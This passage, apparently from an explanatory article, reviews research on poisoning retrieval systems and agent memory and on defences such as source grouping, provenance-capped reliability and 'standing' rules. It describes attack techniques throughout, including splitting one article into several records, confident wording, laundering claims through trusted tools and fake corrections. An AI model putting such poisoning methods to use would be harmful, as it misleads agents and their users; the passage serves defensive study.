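RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the retrieval of poisoned documents under all four attacks tested. RAGPart was slightly better at stopping attacks, and RAGMask at preserving ordinary retrieval. However, the poisoned documents in these tests were irrelevant ones with text added to get them retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a plain false statement such as "The capital of France is Berlin". That sentence closely resembles a question about the capital of France, so a working retriever should find it.

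### Counting copies once

A vote among documents also gives an author one vote per page. Suppose four pages all give the answer "yes", each with a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself. Starting from even odds, they raise the odds to 256 to 1 if their sources are independent, but only to 4 to 1 if three are copies of the fourth.

Language models often count copies as extra evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave six models conflicting evidence on disputed questions and measured the relative probability of two prepared answers. Showing four copies of one source raised the probability of the answer it supported by 9 to 52 percentage points.

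They then tested whether dividing the text into records differently, without changing its wording or order, would change the answer. When they split 160 words from one document into four records, the supported answer gained 10 to 33 points. When they merged extracts from four separate documents into one record, it lost 9 to 32 points. A model that treats each record as a separate source would behave this way, and an attacker can exploit such a model by publishing one article in four parts.

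Some of this effect came from formatting, because four records have more headings than one. When both versions had the same number of headings, dividing the text still helped in all 16 comparisons, but by only 0.6 to 13 points.

The results were less consistent when the four texts restated the same claims in different styles, as an advertising campaign might. Presenting them as four records instead of one helped the campaign by 10 to 27 points in three models and hurt it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. The order of the evidence also mattered. For Qwen3-8B, presenting four independent texts separately helped by 41 points in one order and hurt by 50 in the other.

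Liu and colleagues also summarise other experiments from 2026. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse models' preference for more credible sources. Naphade found that several paraphrases of one argument can outweigh distinct arguments. In a test without an attacker, Ross and colleagues found that duplicates hardly improved accuracy, while more varied documents improved it considerably.

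Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source before the model sees them. Within each group, the system deletes exact copies, so they add nothing, and keeps everything that differs. Each group can then contribute only a limited amount to the total. Grouping records wrongly can make the system overcount or undercount evidence. If it mistakes four independent sources for one, evidence worth 256 to 1 counts as only 4 to 1.

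The researchers supplied the groups themselves, and finding them is harder. They point out that no program can always identify the groups from the text, because one person or four people could have written the same four pages. In their campaign test, methods that look for matching text found none of the rewritten versions. A method that compares meaning found them all, but the researchers had written the texts from fixed templates. Outside such a test, honest sources may also resemble each other because they report the same fact.

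### A memory that stores beliefs

Many agents store what they read and use it in later sessions, so one false statement can mislead them repeatedly. Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that an attacker could plant false records in an agent's memory just by sending it ordinary queries. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) studies whether an agent can resist poisoning by storing probabilities instead of facts. It is a single-author preprint, and most of its evidence comes from tests Singh made himself.

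Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. When it reads a statement, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. The update depends on the statement's reliability r, its assumed probability of naming the true value. Nous assumes that errors are spread evenly over the other values, like those of the predictor in the four-choice exam questions. With n possible values, a statement then has a likelihood ratio of

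r(n − 1)/(1 − r)

in favour of the value it names over any other.

The Bayesian update did not help at first. Singh tested it on three conversations from LoCoMo, an existing benchmark of long conversations, and had a language model judge the answers. Keeping the newest value did about as well, scoring 72 compared with 70 for the Bayesian update. The conversations rarely contained contradictions, and Nous gave every statement the same reliability.

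In a simulation with many contradictions, Nous scored 67 when all statements had the same reliability, and a simple rule of keeping the newest value scored 74. When Singh supplied each source's actual reliability, Nous scored 100 and the simple rule still scored 74.

An agent won't usually be told how reliable each source is, so Singh had a language model estimate it from the wording. The model gave confident statements an average reliability of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. On 60 new scenarios, Nous then scored 100, compared with 67 for keeping the newest value and 90 for a language model that read all the statements. Singh had made confidence a good guide to truth in the scenarios behind these scores. Nous scored 0 on another group, left out of these scores, in which the false statements were confident and the true ones hedged.

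An attacker can write confidently. Singh used words like "confirmed" and "verified" in a false statement that a database had changed, and the statement received a reliability of 0.96.

His solution is to limit reliability by provenance:

reliability = the lower of the channel's trust and the reliability suggested by the wording.

A web page with a trust of 0.2 then can't get a higher reliability, however confident it sounds. In a simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker repeated a false value through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

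| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps the most common value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Judges reliability by wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limits reliability by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, fifty false statements make Nous more confident of the truth. With two possible values, a reliability of 0.2 gives a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so Nous counts each statement as evidence against the value it states. An attacker who knew this could make Nous reject the true value by repeating it. If the four trusted statements had a reliability of 0.9, they would establish odds of 6,561 to 1 in favour of the true value, and seven true statements from the distrusted channel would overturn them. Singh doesn't report a test of this attack.

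To ignore a channel, Nous would have to give it a reliability of 1/n, where n is the number of possible values, which makes the ratio 1. Singh says the defence works at any volume if the channel's trust is at most 0.5, which is correct for two values. With more than five values, the ratio is above 1 even at a trust of 0.2, so an attacker could succeed by repeating a claim.

The defence also depends on knowing where each statement originally came from. When Singh sent the false statements through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. The success rate fell back to 0% only when the statements kept the low trust level of their original source. That requires tracking information through every tool that handles it, which Singh simulated but didn't build. He also assigned the trust levels by hand.

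### A real publisher making a false claim

Even perfect tracking can't stop someone who lies under their own name. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had agents choose between two software packages using descriptions written by their publishers. One description falsely claimed that the rival package was no longer being developed. That description contained no instructions, and its recorded origin was correct.

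In one test without a defence, the agent chose the liar's package in all 72 cases. Adding a valid digital signature only reduced this to 69, and in half the cases the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description with its publisher's name made no difference. But results varied greatly between models. When the agent had to call a tool to install a package, GPT-5.5 never chose the liar's, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 43 of 72 cases.

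A publisher benefits from saying that a rival package has been abandoned whether or not it is true, so a Bayesian would give the claim little weight. Louck and colleagues turn this into a rule they call standing, under which publishers may make claims about their own packages but not about anyone else's, unless the platform has given them that authority. A program can check whether a claim follows the rule without knowing whether the claim is true, although it needs a language model to work out whom the claim is about.

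The check flagged 6 of 645 pairs of honest descriptions. When Louck and colleagues used it to decide which descriptions to edit, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. On thirteen other agents, deleting the flagged sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% to 10.3%. Attackers who knew how the check worked could get claims past it, but those claims changed only 6 of 348 decisions. The rule doesn't cover lies that publishers tell about their own products.

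### When the lone source is right

All of these defences can also suppress the truth. Suppose nine pages give a company's old address and one gives its new address. A vote will choose the old address, and a filter that looks for agreement may remove the only correct page. Requiring standing can exclude a publisher's true warning that a rival package is unsafe, because an honest publisher has no more right to speak about a rival's package than a dishonest one.

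Attackers also exploit the fact that information changes. Tan and colleagues describe the CorruptRAG attack, in which a poisoned document says that the correct answer is out of date and gives a false new one. A genuine correction has the same form, so the wording can't show whether a correction is genuine or false.

Grouping sources by origin can raise the odds that the lone page is right. If the other nine pages are independent and each source is right 80% of the time, the odds against the lone page are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. But if all nine copied the address from one directory, there are only two sources and the odds are even. The agent should then check the address instead of choosing the more common one.

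Singh measured how distrusting true corrections affects accuracy. When the corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% overall. It fell to 21% in the noisiest scenarios but only to 88% where contradictions were rare. Some of this loss may come from the update formula, which can treat a distrusted statement as evidence that the statement is false. Giving the channel a trust of 1/n would prevent that, but the correction would then leave Nous's beliefs unchanged.

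These figures allow a rough estimate of when the limit on trust is worth having. Suppose a share *a* of the contradictions from a distrusted channel are attacks and the rest are true corrections. Without the limit, the agent is right about all the corrections and none of the attacks. With it, the agent is right about all the attacks and 54% of the corrections. The limit therefore improves accuracy if

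a + 0.54(1 − a) > 1 − a,

which means that attacks must make up more than about 32% of the contradictions. If accepting a false statement does ten times as much harm as missing a correction, the figure falls to about 4%.
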